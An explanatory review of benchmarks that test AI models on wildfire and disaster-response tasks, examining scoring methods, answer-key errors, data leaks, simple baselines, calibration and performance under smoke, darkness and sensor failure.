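Random guessing would score 29 percent. Without the statistics, every model scored 12 to 20 percentage points higher with the colour photograph than with the thermal image. This doesn't show that thermal cameras are less useful at a fire, because many of the questions are about vegetation, roads and buildings, which are easier to see in colour, and these models may have been trained on few thermal images. In the published results, no model was tested with both images, although Gemini had both when it labelled them.

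The statistics helped mainly with questions about heat. When Qwen3-VL had the colour photograph, the statistics raised its accuracy from 62 to 72 percent on six such questions and left it at about 51 percent on the other 28. On the temperature of the hottest part of the fire, its accuracy rose from 59 to 89 percent. But the benchmark's example prompt lists the maximum temperature, so this question may require little more than matching a number to a range. When software can calculate a quantity from sensor data, it is safer for an emergency service to use that value than to have a model estimate it from a picture.

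Adding the statistics lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 76 to 70 percent on questions about whether something, such as smoke or a building, was present. All four models are small enough for an emergency service to run on its own computers, and their scores give little idea of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Other emergency benchmarks

*DisasterVQA*, by Al-Mohannadi, Firoz and colleagues, uses photographs that people posted on social media. GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, and human reviewers corrected or discarded them in two rounds. The benchmark also includes 12 images that only resemble disasters, such as fireworks, to test whether models would raise false alarms.

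*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on text alone. Each question is based on a passage from a disaster-related document, and the correct answer is the one the passage supports. Models answered under three conditions: with no passage, with the right passage, and with the right passage mixed with four plausible but unhelpful ones. GPT-5.2 answered 93.1, 99.7 and 96.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, respectively. Comparing these scores separates what a model can answer from its training from what it can find in several documents, which is useful because responders rarely receive only the relevant one.

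*Obshazard-bench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives models raw measurements from weather satellites, from which they have to predict what kind of disaster will occur, when it will arrive, how long it will last and how much harm it will do. The events and their outcomes come from EM-DAT, an international disaster database.

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests planning. A model reads descriptions of 26 software tools, such as a flood-depth predictor and a damage detector, and must choose which to run, in what order and with what inputs. The correct plans follow workflows that experts designed.

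| Benchmark | Size | Source of answers | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisasterVQA | 4,405 questions on 1,395 images | GPT-4o drafts corrected by people | Exact match, F1 or an AI judge | GPT-4.1-mini: 0.91 for yes or no, 0.85 for multiple choice, 0.83 for free text |
| DisastQA | 3,000 questions | Document passages, with human checks | Exact match or share of key facts | With the right passage: 99.7% for multiple choice (GPT-5.2 and Qwen-3-8B), 96.5% of key facts (Gemini-3 Pro) |
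| Obshazard-bench | 4,202 questions on 127 disasters | EM-DAT records | Partial credit from 0 to 1 | GPT-5.5: 0.283 |
| DisasterBench | 233 planning tasks | Expert-designed workflows | Exact match of the whole plan | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 73.4% |

EDM-Bench comes closest to testing decisions. In *Can Large Language Models Effectively Support Decision-Making in Sudden Emergencies?*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,179 tasks, ranging from simple judgements and multiple choice to short answers and full emergency reports. They also built a library of 3,406 emergency regulations to guide a model's reasoning. Regulations can establish whether an action is permitted, but often not which permitted action is best.

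### Scoring different kinds of answer

The best results in the table can't be ranked against one another, because a score of 70 percent is easy under some scoring methods and very hard under others.

Multiple choice is the simplest to score, since a program only has to compare two letters. But a model can guess, and guessing pays better when there are fewer options. Testers can correct for this:

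corrected score = (accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

Given only colour photographs, Qwen3-VL correctly answered 51.7 percent of WildFireVQA's flight-planning questions and 40.4 percent of its location questions. Guessing would get 31.3 and 15.5 percent right. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 29.7 and 29.4 percent, so the 11-point gap comes almost entirely from the difference in the number of answer options.

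Some multiple-choice questions have several correct options. DisasterVQA scores these with F1, which counts the correct options that a model selects (hits), the wrong ones it selects and the correct ones it leaves out:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + wrong selections + omissions)

If each question had one correct option, a model that always selected it along with one wrong option would score 0.67. This is generous when the options exclude each other. Al-Mohannadi and colleagues found models selecting both the correct option and one that contradicted it, for example when counting vehicles, and a dispatcher couldn't act on two contradictory counts.

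Numerical answers are harder to score because some wrong answers are nearly right. WildFireVQA turns them into ranges. If 1.9 percent of a scene exceeds 400 °C, the correct range is "under 2%", and estimates of 2.1 percent and 20 percent both get no credit. Obshazard-bench instead gives more credit the closer an answer is to the true value. Neither method takes account of the direction of the error, although underestimating the number of injured people may do far more harm than overestimating it by the same amount.

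DisasterBench scores structured plans by the strictest method. A plan is correct only if it has the right number of steps and every step has the right tool, inputs, outputs and links to earlier steps. Failing a whole plan for one wrong input is reasonable because the later tools would then work on the wrong data. A workable plan that differed from the encoded answer would also fail, so reviewers checked that each task description matched only one plan.

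An all-or-nothing score doesn't show what went wrong, so Chen and colleagues also report partial scores. When Llama-3.3-70B had to give a plan straight away, it chose the right tools for 61 percent of tasks but got the whole plan right for only 39 percent. The researchers also recorded the first error in each failed plan. Under four of the five prompting methods, the most common first error was choosing the wrong tool.

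Longer plans failed much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was nearly perfect on one-step tasks but got about 53 to 61 percent of four-step tasks right. If each step independently succeeded 98 percent of the time, all four would succeed in 92 percent of tasks. Small independent errors therefore can't explain the drop, and each step must have been harder within a longer plan.

Free text is the hardest to score. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which rewards similar phrasing. In DisastQA, Gemma-7B had the highest score on one such measure when given the right passage (0.467, against 0.286 for GPT-5.2), but its answers contained fewer of the key facts than GPT-5.2's (90 percent, against 95 percent).

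Experts divided 200 reference answers into an average of 4.4 key facts each, and annotators checked every model's answers for those facts. With 20 models and three conditions, this amounts to about 53,000 yes-or-no judgements. False statements do not lower the score, so an answer that included every key fact and one dangerous error would still score 100 percent.

DisasterVQA avoids most of this work by having GPT-4o judge whether a free-text answer means the same as the encoded one. People checked 196 of its judgements and found one error. By the Wilson formula, the judge's error rate is between 0.1 and 2.8 percent. The judge is accurate enough to compare models that score around 80 percent, but not to show that a model is right 99 percent of the time.

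### What such benchmarks do well

The clearest advantage is that comparisons can be repeated. Every model answers the same questions, so testers comparing two models can ignore the questions that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose model A is right on 92 percent of 1,000 separate questions and model B on 90 percent. If they had answered different questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so B might be the better model. If they answered the same questions, and A was right on 40 that B got wrong while B was right on 20 that A got wrong, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. A service can also rerun the same test whenever a developer updates a model.

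Automatic scoring makes large samples practical. A program can score all 207,298 WildFireVQA answers without a human judge, and testers can look at each question or condition separately. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because all the frames come from three burns and many overlap. But even on a modest benchmark, separate scores can reveal a weakness that an average hides. GPT-4.1-mini got 91 percent of DisasterVQA's yes-or-no questions right overall, but only 84 percent of those about access, such as whether a fire engine could use a road.

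Benchmarks are most useful for exposing models that clearly can't do a task, because this takes far fewer cases than proving that a model is reliable. A tester needs at least 59 fires to show that a detector misses fewer than 5 percent, but can reject one that misses 4 of the first 20. A detector with a 5 percent miss rate would do that badly less than 2 percent of the time. A service can therefore use a benchmark to drop weak products before paying for a local trial.

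A low score is evidence that a model lacks ability only if the inputs contain the answer. In Obshazard-bench, models estimate deaths and economic damage from atmospheric measurements, even for some earthquakes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.314 on estimating impacts with data from 14 days before the event and 0.279 with data from the end of the event. If the measurements were informative, the later ones should have raised the score. Even an excellent analyst might score poorly with these inputs.

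### What a high score supports

A high score on a well-made benchmark shows that a model can do the tested task on similar cases with the same kinds of input. It is also a good reason to prefer that model to a lower-scoring one for further testing. The source of the benchmark's answers determines what else the score shows. A high-scoring model is usually right about the measured quantity if the answers came from a sensor, but if they came from annotators or another AI model, it usually matches answers that may themselves be wrong.

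Al-Mohannadi and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark scores as a sign that a model is ready for use in disasters, and DisastQA and DisasterBench give much the same warning about theirs. The caution is warranted because all three tests assess only the model's answer, not what a responder would do with it.

Suppose a model matched 95 percent of the encoded answers to WildFireVQA's question about active hotspots. A fire chief could conclude that, on drone images of controlled burns, the model usually agrees with the 200 °C rule and the size limits. That would justify trying the model on images from the chief's own district. To compare the model's errors with a tolerable error rate, the chief would also need separate miss and false alarm rates, which the testers can calculate from the same answers.

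## Checking whether a benchmark score means what it seems to

A precise benchmark score can mislead. The answer key may contain errors, the test may give away its answers, or a rule that uses no AI may score as well as the model. A tester can check for each fault, and should start with the answer key because errors there distort every later result.

AI4Fire, a wildfire benchmark, is a useful case because Zhao and colleagues looked for faults in the public data they used and in their own test. They tested 35 models. The six core models, which did all five tasks and the extra checks, were Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Maverick. Ten others did all five tasks, and 19 that accept only text did two or three.

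In the benchmark's paired design, each model answers every item twice, first with only the basic input and then with one extra piece of information added. Since the items are the same, a difference between the two scores must come from the extra information or from chance. The ranges below are for the six core models.

| Task (items) | Measure | Extra information | Without it | With it | Simple rule |
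|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting smoke (196) | Smoke images found | Earlier clear image from the same camera | 51–64% | 55–74% | Measure change between images: 92%, with 43% false alarms |
| Drone image questions (408) | Accuracy | Temperature summary | 53–65% | 54–66% | Give the commonest answer: 63% |
| Forecasting fire danger (386) | Average precision | Typical weather for the month | 0.49–0.70 | 0.52–0.68 | Rank by temperature: 0.65 |
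| Forecasting staffing (300) | Error (lower is better) | Similar past fires | 0.157–0.193 | 0.170–0.248 | Repeat today's number: 0.146 |
| Database questions (156) | Accuracy | Tool that queries the database | 0–16% | 88.5–100% | Best fixed answer per question type: 14% |

Average precision measures how well a model ranks cases. The tester sorts the cases from highest to lowest stated probability, calculates the positive predictive value of the list down to each real fire, and averages the results. A perfect ranking scores 1.

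The models did best on the database questions. With the tool, the four proprietary models made one error in 624 answers. Most errors by Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Maverick, the two models with downloadable weights, came from guessing the database's date format. When asked how many fires Arizona had in the summer of 2001, Qwen3-VL searched for "06/01/2001" where the database has "6/1/2001", found nothing and answered 0 instead of 2,081.

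### Wrong answers in the key

The tester should first compare a sample of the benchmark's answer key with the raw data. AI4Fire took its drone questions from WildFireVQA, whose key counts a fire as active only if part of the image reaches 200 °C. In 67 images of fires, the highest recorded temperature was exactly 187.424 °C. That many fires would not peak at the same thousandth of a degree, so the camera or later processing must have capped the readings at that value. No pixel in these images could then reach 200 °C, so the key lists the fires as smouldering or absent. Zhao and colleagues saw smoke plumes and burning lines in the images they sampled. The fault affects nine questions per image, or 603 answers in the key.

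Another of the three burns in WildFireVQA may have a bigger problem. Of its 1,285 fire images, 885 have the same maximum temperature reading, 205.72 °C. In the answer key, none of these 885 has anything above 400 °C, but if the readings were clipped at about 206 °C, nobody can know whether that is correct. AI4Fire used no images from this burn.

Because of errors like these, a model lost a point for correctly reporting one of the 67 fires and gained one for missing it. When the core models were given the temperature summary, 34 of their 288 answers to questions that the summary should settle didn't match the answer key. Fifteen of those 34 were about clipped images. Leaving out all the answers about clipped images lowers the error rate from 11.8 to 7.4 percent.

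An easy way to find bad labels is to look for questions that every model gets wrong. All 16 models that did the drone task missed the same 14 questions about hotspots or fire. The answer key labels these images as having no hotspot or no fire, although their hottest points were between 272 and 567 °C. The key leaves out small hot patches, but the prompt defined a hotspot as a place hotter than its surroundings.

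### Answer keys written by AI models

If an AI model wrote the answer key, the tester must also check whether the key favours that model. *DisasterVLG* (Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.24 million disaster photographs from the social network X and used GPT-5 to write captions, questions and answers for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro then proposed corrections for a test set of about 38,000 images. People inspected a sample of these corrections and found that about 70 percent of the large ones were valid, but fewer than 20 percent of the moderate ones were. *DisasterVLG* accepted all the large corrections and rejected the rest, so it must have accepted some bad corrections and rejected some good ones.

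Experts later checked 3,000 of the answers and found that about 2 percent needed changing, so even a perfect model's answers would differ from the key on about 2 percent of questions.

GPT-5 wrote the questions and the answer key, and was also tested on them. It scored highest on 12 of 13 measures among the models that had not trained on the dataset. It may simply have been the best of them, but it's unclear from the scores how much it gained from having written the key. Even so, its answers matched the key on only 77.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 had its own notes on each photograph when it wrote the questions but only the photograph when it was tested, so some of the answers may be hard to see in the image.

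A model can also score well by imitating the style of the answer key. Diba and colleagues trained a smaller model on GPT-5's annotations. On open-ended questions, it beat GPT-5 by 17.7 points on a measure of wording shared with the key, but by only 2.3 points on a measure of factual agreement. They accept that part of the gain probably reflects style.

Other research has found this kind of bias in several models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), models wrote translation tests and graded the answers, and each model ranked itself first. More varied source texts only partly reduced the bias. *Silencer* (2025) found bias when a model supplied a benchmark's questions and labels, although some models scored worse than expected on model-written tests.

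AI4Fire shows no obvious bias toward the model family that helped label it. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped label 276 of its drone questions, but without the temperature summary, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro got 68.8 percent of these right, while Claude Opus 5 got 73.6 percent. A stronger check would be to have people label a sample of the same questions and see whether the models' ranking changes.

### Leaks

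A leak is information in a test that gives away the answer but wouldn't be available in real use. To find leaks, a tester can try to predict the answers from each input alone, including timestamps, file names and the order of the options.

The fire-danger task uses Mesogeos, a public dataset on Mediterranean wildfires. One column records the area burned, which is above zero for every fire in the test set and zero for every other case. Ranking cases by this column gives a perfect average precision of 1.000, but a forecaster can't know today how much land will burn tomorrow. The Mesogeos developers left the column out of their models, as did Zhao and colleagues. A developer who used the whole file by mistake could report a perfect forecast.

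AI4Fire's smoke test also had a leak in its second run, where models compared each image with an earlier smoke-free one from the same camera. The earlier image was taken 9 to 30 minutes before the images without smoke, but 44 to 80 minutes before those with smoke. Because every image had the time printed on it, a model could have got every answer right from the gap between the two times alone.

The researchers repeated the test on 168 of the images, using gaps of 10, 20 and 30 minutes for both kinds and covering the printed times. The earlier image still helped the models find more smoke, by 6.3 percentage points compared with 8.1 before, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy of the simple detector, which measures how much the picture has changed, fell from 73 to 54 percent, close to chance, because it had mostly been detecting the passage of time. Without the repeated test,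 a reader might have concluded that this detector found smoke better than any of the AI models.

The order of the answer options can also help a model guess the correct answer. The first option was correct for 25 of the 50 multiple-choice questions released with Fire360, a set of questions about firefighting videos. The questions also didn't identify the videos, so Zhao and colleagues dropped the set.

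Models may also have seen a public test during training. On the database task, no model got more than 16 percent right without the tool. This is some evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers would not have needed the tool. The researchers did not measure prior exposure to the test for the other tasks.

### Removing the image

Models can often answer a question about a picture without seeing the picture. Testers can check how much a score depends on the images by asking the same questions without them. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from medical questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on questions from *JAMA*.

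Some of this is legitimate, because the text describes the patient. The researchers therefore picked 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7 percent right without it, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones, its accuracy without the image fell to exactly 20 percent, so the original wrong options had evidently contained clues. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3 to 90.9 percent, so even a score with the image depends heavily on the choice of wrong options.

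GPT-4o, an older model, got only 3.4 percent right without the image because it usually declined to answer. It ranked last on accuracy, although declining was the safest response.

Gu and colleagues also swapped the images in 40 questions for ones that matched a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. This suggests that the model often failed to use the new image, although the new images may also have been harder to read.

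The problem also occurs outside medicine. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. In every case, a model's accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. Models also described images they had not received. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that this happens partly because training data never include missing or mismatched images, so a model learns to answer as if it had seen a typical one. People mostly take and share pictures of noteworthy things, so the picture a model describes is likely to show something noteworthy too.

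If that is right, a smoke detection model might report a fire when its camera has failed. Neither paper tested this, but a service can easily do so by sending the model black images and images from the wrong camera. The model should abstain, meaning that it declines to answer and leaves the case to a person, and the service can count any other response as an error.

### Simple rules on the same items

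A score means little without a baseline, which is the score a simple rule or existing practice would get on the same items. For the staffing forecast, Zhao and colleagues used the rule that tomorrow's number will equal today's. That rule was wrong by an average of 14.6 percent of a fire's usual staffing. No core model did better, and giving the models examples of similar fires made five of the six worse. Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Maverick mostly multiplied today's number by the median change in the examples. For one fire with 78 people assigned, the median change was a factor of 1.38, so Qwen3-VL predicted 108, but the number the next day was still 78.

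The average error somewhat favors the rule that never predicts a change, though. Staffing changed by more than a tenth on only 116 of the 300 days, and the rule is nearly right on the rest. On those 116 days, the rule's error was 0.337, while Claude Opus 5's was 0.295 without the examples. Claude Opus 5 got the direction of the change right 67 percent of the time. Its overall error was higher than the rule's because it also predicted changes on a quarter of the stable days. A fire manager who mainly wants warning of a change might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 5 to the rule.

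Always giving the most common answer to each type of drone question scores 62.7 percent, a much harder baseline than random guessing. The best core model scored 65.7 percent, and no core model beat the rule by more than chance could explain. But when the 14 questions with disputed labels are left out, Claude Opus 5 with the temperature summary beats the rule by 6.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 12.8). Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison only after seeing the results, so they treat it as a reason to recheck the labels and not as a finding.

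For fire danger, only two core models ranked cases better than a rule that uses the previous day's highest temperature. A conventional classifier trained on 19,504 earlier cases reached an average precision of 0.851, against 0.697 for the best core model. The language models were given no training examples, so the comparison doesn't show what they could do with more help. Even so, a service should try a classifier before buying one of these models for this task.

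On smoke, the models beat the simple detector by 19 to 33 points of accuracy once the time leak was gone. They also raised few false alarms, at most 2 on the 84 clear images when they had no earlier image to compare. But even a model with no false alarms on those 84 images could have a true rate as high as 3.5 percent, which would mean about 350,000 false alarms a day on a network that takes 10 million photographs a day. The models found only 25 to 50 percent of the smoke images from the first ten minutes of a fire. AI4Fire has no scores from human experts, so it can't show whether a trained lookout would do better.

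### Probabilities and the base rate

The tester should also check a model's calibration. In AI4Fire's fire-danger task, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.119 to 0.326 for the core models. A rule that used only the month had a gap of 0.037.

Much of this apparent miscalibration came from the test. The Mesogeos dataset was built with about two cases without a fire for every case with one, which gave AI4Fire's sample a base rate of 33.9 percent. The prompt didn't mention this rate, and very few places have a wildfire on a typical day, so a model had good reason to give low probabilities.

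The size of the effect is easy to calculate using odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds in the test = odds in the field × (base-rate odds in the test ÷ base-rate odds in the field)

Suppose the base rate of fires in the field is 1 percent and a model correctly gives a place a 2 percent risk. The base-rate odds are 0.0101 in the field and 0.513 in the test, so the test raises the odds of a fire by a factor of about 51. In the test, about 51 percent of places with the same evidence would have a fire, so the model's 2 percent would look badly wrong even though it was right in the field. This calculation assumes that the fires and non-fires in the test resemble those in the field. That isn't quite true of Mesogeos, which takes its cases without a fire from places at least 62 kilometres from any burned area.

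When Zhao and colleagues added one sentence stating the base rate, the gap for the four proprietary models fell from 0.119–0.279 to 0.025–0.148. The share of cases in which GPT-6 Astra predicted a fire rose from 4 percent to 25 percent. Qwen3-VL hardly changed, and Llama 4 Maverick improved but its probabilities were still less accurate than the month rule's. A service should therefore ask for the base rate behind any calibration figure, then check the model's probabilities on cases from the service's own area.

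### Scoring rules and model settings

The last check is how much the score depends on the testers' choices. In *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts which 5-kilometre squares of California will have a fire in 12 hours. They scored its predictions by F1, which combines misses and false alarms, under three rules for what counts as correct.

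| Rule | F1 for the same predictions |
|---|---|
| Same square and same time | 0.45% |
| Nearby square or time | 29.7% |
| Either of the above | 59.1% |

A developer could call this model useless or promising based on the same predictions, depending on the scoring rule. The rule also affects which model looks best. AlphaEarth, a general model of the Earth's surface, had the highest score under the strictest rule, at 2.1 percent. Under the loosest rule, it scored 37.4 percent, while ClimaX, a weather model, scored 60.2 percent.

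The right scoring rule depends on the decision. An agency moving crews into a region can use a forecast that is one square off, but a crew looking for the fire may not be able to use it. Xu and colleagues argue that testers should fix and report the rule before comparing models. Their own rules need more explanation. An exact match is also a nearby match, so the third rule should add nothing to the second.

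Technical limits can also change a score. In the smoke test, Zhao and colleagues at first set the limit on answer length so low that Gemini 3.1 Pro was cut off on 40 of 196 images. Harder images tend to need longer answers, so the limit was removing hard cases from the model's score. The researchers raised the limit and reran the test. Testers can catch this kind of fault by reading the raw answers as well as the scores.

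AI4Fire did not set the reasoning parameter, its most important setting, in any of its requests. This parameter controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. No reasoning was reported for either Claude model, and very little was reported for GPT-6 Astra. The models were also given no worked examples. The negative findings therefore apply to these models at their default settings, and the models might do better if asked to reason.

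The trained models suggest where reasoning could help. On fire danger, the classifier did much better with the same weather and terrain figures, so those figures contain information that the language models failed to use. On staffing, a model trained on 30,869 days of past fires had an error of 0.144, hardly better than the 0.146 from repeating today's number. The reports may not contain enough information to forecast staffing much better, in which case more reasoning would add little.

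### What repairs can and cannot fix

Developers can fairly reply that these faults belong to particular tests and that testers can repair them. AI4Fire supports this, since its researchers matched the time gaps, stated the base rate and raised the answer limit within the same project. The repairs often worked in the models' favor. Their smoke results mostly held up, and their calibration was better than it had looked. Other findings survived the repairs. When the researchers chose more similar past fires for the staffing task, all six core models improved, but still none beat the simple rule.

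Even an answer key without errors would have limits. Corrected staffing records would still show only how many people managers assigned, which depends partly on who was available that day. WildFireVQA's key could be right about every hotspot without showing whether a crew should go near one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't check whether a model's advice could put firefighters in danger.

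A tester can fix a wrong temperature label by rechecking the image. But no record shows what would have happened if a commander had sent the crew somewhere else, so for many decisions the benchmark has no correct answer to score against.

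## Testing in smoke, darkness and unfamiliar conditions

A benchmark covers only the scenes its developers collected, even if its answer key is entirely correct. In a real emergency, the smoke may be thicker, the camera may be different, a sensor may have failed or the image may be five minutes old. Any of these can lower a model's accuracy, and testers can measure the drop by creating the same conditions in a test.

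### One model on synthetic and real fires

*Vision Language Models for Primary Structure Threat Identification in Wildland Urban Interface* (Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor, Georgia Tech, November 2026) tested a model on the same task with synthetic pictures and with video of a real fire. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had to name the visible structure most at risk from the advancing flames, a judgement that a commander makes before deciding which house to defend. It is an open model with 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and it received no worked examples.

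For the synthetic pictures, the researchers wrote 491 layouts. Each set the positions of the fire, buildings, fuel and barriers, which determined the structure in most danger. An image generator produced 1,824 pictures from the layouts. For the real fire, the researchers took 45 frames from three cameras at a controlled burn with the fire department in Columbus, Georgia. They checked the model's answers against an on-site record of how the fire advanced.

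| Images | Correct answers | Accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,700 of 1,808 | 94.0% | Not calculated |
| Real burn, all cameras | 27 of 39 | 69.2% | 16.0% |
| Ground-level video camera | 12 of 14 | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Ground-level smartphone | 7 of 14 | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Overhead camera | 8 of 11 | 72.7% | 14.3% |

These figures exclude pictures for which the model gave no valid answer, including six frames from the burn. A commander would get no help from those six, and counting them as failures lowers accuracy on the real fire to 60 percent. The same correction lowers the synthetic result only slightly, to 93.2 percent.

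The 69.2 percent figure is also imprecise. Its 95 percent Wilson interval, about 54 to 81 percent, is too narrow because the frames show only 15 scenes from one fire. The evidence for ranking the cameras is weaker still. If the video camera and the phone gave equally usable pictures, a gap as large as 12 out of 14 against 7 out of 14 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Many of the errors came from misjudging where things were. In the ground-level video, the model sometimes named a background building that looked close to the flames only because the image was flat. In the phone video, filmed from the opposite side with a metal fence between the foreground and background, the model gave answers such as "building behind fence". In the overhead view, it sometimes chose a car that had already burned. Its intermediate output showed that it had treated two neighbouring stacks of pallets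 as a single burning mass, then looked elsewhere for something at risk.

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat here. In the published example frames, the correct answer is always the stack of pallets next to the burning one, so always choosing the unburned object nearest the fire would have got them all right.

Several differences besides realism could explain part of the 25-point gap between the two sets. The researchers told the image generator to include clear visual cues and leave out stray roads, fences and buildings. Generated pictures with several structures had letters on them, so the model could answer "House B", and some pictures had only one house. Frames from the burn had six or seven possible targets and no letters, and the structures at risk were pallets instead of houses.

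The result is also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because the researchers tested one small model with one prompt. But a single frame would limit any model, since it doesn't show a house just outside the picture and may give little sign of the wind.

### Changing one condition at a time

To measure the effect of smoke alone, a tester needs the same scene with and without it. *FireNav* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind for robots that follow written instructions inside a burning building. It has 60 simulated indoor scenes, each with four arrangements of fires, trapped people and obstacles. Software draws every view twice from the same camera position, once with smoke, poor light, glare and blur and once without them. The clear version keeps the flames and the people, so only the visibility differs.

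Ding and colleagues also keep all versions of a scene together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a developer could train a model on the clear picture of a room and test it on the smoky one, and the model might do well only because the room was in its training data. A fire department testing a product on its own district should check that none of the test streets were in the developer's training data.

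Some systems clean up a smoky image before the model analyses it. This can make the image sharper but distort details that matter for the decision. Testers should therefore run the system with and without this step, and compare how good the decisions are rather than how clear the images look.

Simulated conditions also have to resemble real ones. *HorusEye* (Yara, 2026) made "thermal" images by converting colour photographs to greyscale. These images contain no information about heat, so a model's results on them can't show how well it would perform with a real thermal camera.

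### Searching a building

*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, August 2026) tested a longer task in which an early failure can spoil everything after it. In its benchmark, EMRD, an evacuation alarm has sounded in a simulated building. A model steers a robot from room to room to check that nobody is left inside, then chooses the safest room for people to gather in. At each step, the model receives one picture and the robot's position. It can turn the robot, move it to a visible object or doorway, or stop and name a room. The study ran eleven models through 16 homes, offices, clinics and schools, for a total of 5,552 runs.

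The test scored four stages separately to find where a failure began. In one version, a program stored the model's notes about the building. In the other, the model had to keep track of everything itself from the pictures and messages so far.

| Stage | Measure | Eight open models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Rooms entered, with notes | 52% on average | 70–98% |
| Map | Objects seen that the model recorded in the right room, with notes | 56% on average | 64–90% |
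| Remember | The same measure without notes | 29% on average | 43–88% |
| Decide | Checkable claims in the explanation that were true, with notes | 62–77% | 60–74% |

The closed models, available only through their developers' services, were Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. When they had notes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each stopped before visiting every room in 74 percent of runs. They had enough time, because a simple program that knew the layout could see at least 95.8 percent of the objects in the same number of steps. In a real evacuation, someone could still be in one of the unvisited rooms.

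La Malfa and colleagues then added darkness, smoke or motion noise. Motion noise makes the robot's movements inexact and its estimate of its position drift. The table shows the effects of each condition at its strongest level.

| Condition | Measure | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness (about 1 lux) | Objects that came clearly into view | −7 points | −12 points |
| Darkness (about 1 lux) | Objects seen that the model recorded correctly | −28 points | −31 points |
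| Smoke (2.5 metres' visibility) | Objects that came clearly into view | −25 points | −39 points |
| Motion noise (twice the normal level) | Error in recorded positions | No significant change | +0.23 metres |

Safety codes require at least one lux of lighting on emergency escape routes, so a building this dark could still comply. In a check using fixed camera views, 104 of 117 large objects remained detectable at one lux, but only 30 did in the densest smoke. The camera therefore captured most objects in the dark, but the models failed to record them correctly, which a better model might fix. In dense smoke, most objects were not visible in the image, so a service would need another sensor, such as a thermal camera, to find them.

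None of the three conditions significantly changed how well the models chose among the rooms they had entered. But in dense smoke the models explored less, so they reached the safest rooms less often.

To limit costs, the researchers turned reasoning off for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon. These settings may be realistic for a robot that has to act every few seconds, but the scores don't show how well the models could perform with more reasoning.

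### Scoring a choice with several good answers

The EMRD prompt asks the model to choose a room using four equally weighted criteria: the room should be free of hazards, not be a corridor, be reachable through few doorways, and be large. More than one room can be acceptable. A choice is acceptable unless another room is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others, a test economists call Pareto dominance.

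In an invented example, a model has entered three rooms.

| Room | Hazards | Corridor | Doorways from the other rooms, in total | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | None | No | 9 | 60 m² |
| Library | None | No | 7 | 45 m² |
| Teachers' room | Coffee machine | No | 9 | 30 m² |

The classroom is larger and the library is easier to reach, so either is acceptable. The teachers' room is not acceptable, because the classroom equals it on two criteria and beats it on the other two.

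A model that never left its first room would always pass this test, because it would have no other room to compare it with. La Malfa and colleagues therefore compare each score with that of a random choice among the rooms entered. With notes, Mistral Small made an acceptable choice in 72 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Argon in 74 percent. But Mistral Small had entered so few rooms that a random choice would have scored 76 percent, compared with 42 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

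The method can accept a room with a hazard because it doesn't rank its criteria by importance. If the teachers' room were the easiest of the three to reach, it would count as acceptable despite the coffee machine. This can't happen in EMRD's buildings when a model has entered every room, but it could when the model has seen only a few. A fire service that regards a hazard as disqualifying should exclude rooms that have it before comparing the rest.

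The explanations need a separate check. Gemini 4 Argon explored and mapped the buildings best, but in the tests with notes, only 60 percent of the checkable claims in its explanations were true, the lowest share of any model. A commander who used the explanation to check the model's choice could easily be misled.

### Guiding people past moving threats

The buildings in EMRD don't change during a run, but *Guide Me Out* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) tested models on evacuations in which the danger could move. A model is given a top-down map of a town and directs three simulated civilians past 12 threats to an exit. The civilians are also AI models, but they see only their surroundings. A civilian's run ends when it reaches an exit or touches a threat, or after 20 turns. Every civilian starts with at least one safe route, so perfect guidance could in principle save everyone when the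 threats stay still.

When Gemma 3 27B sent each civilian a short individual message every turn, 15.7 percent of civilians on the easiest maps ran into a stationary threat. The share rose to 45.6 percent when the threats wandered at random. Sending everyone the same message instead raised Gemma's failure rate by up to 31 percentage points on the easiest maps with stationary threats.

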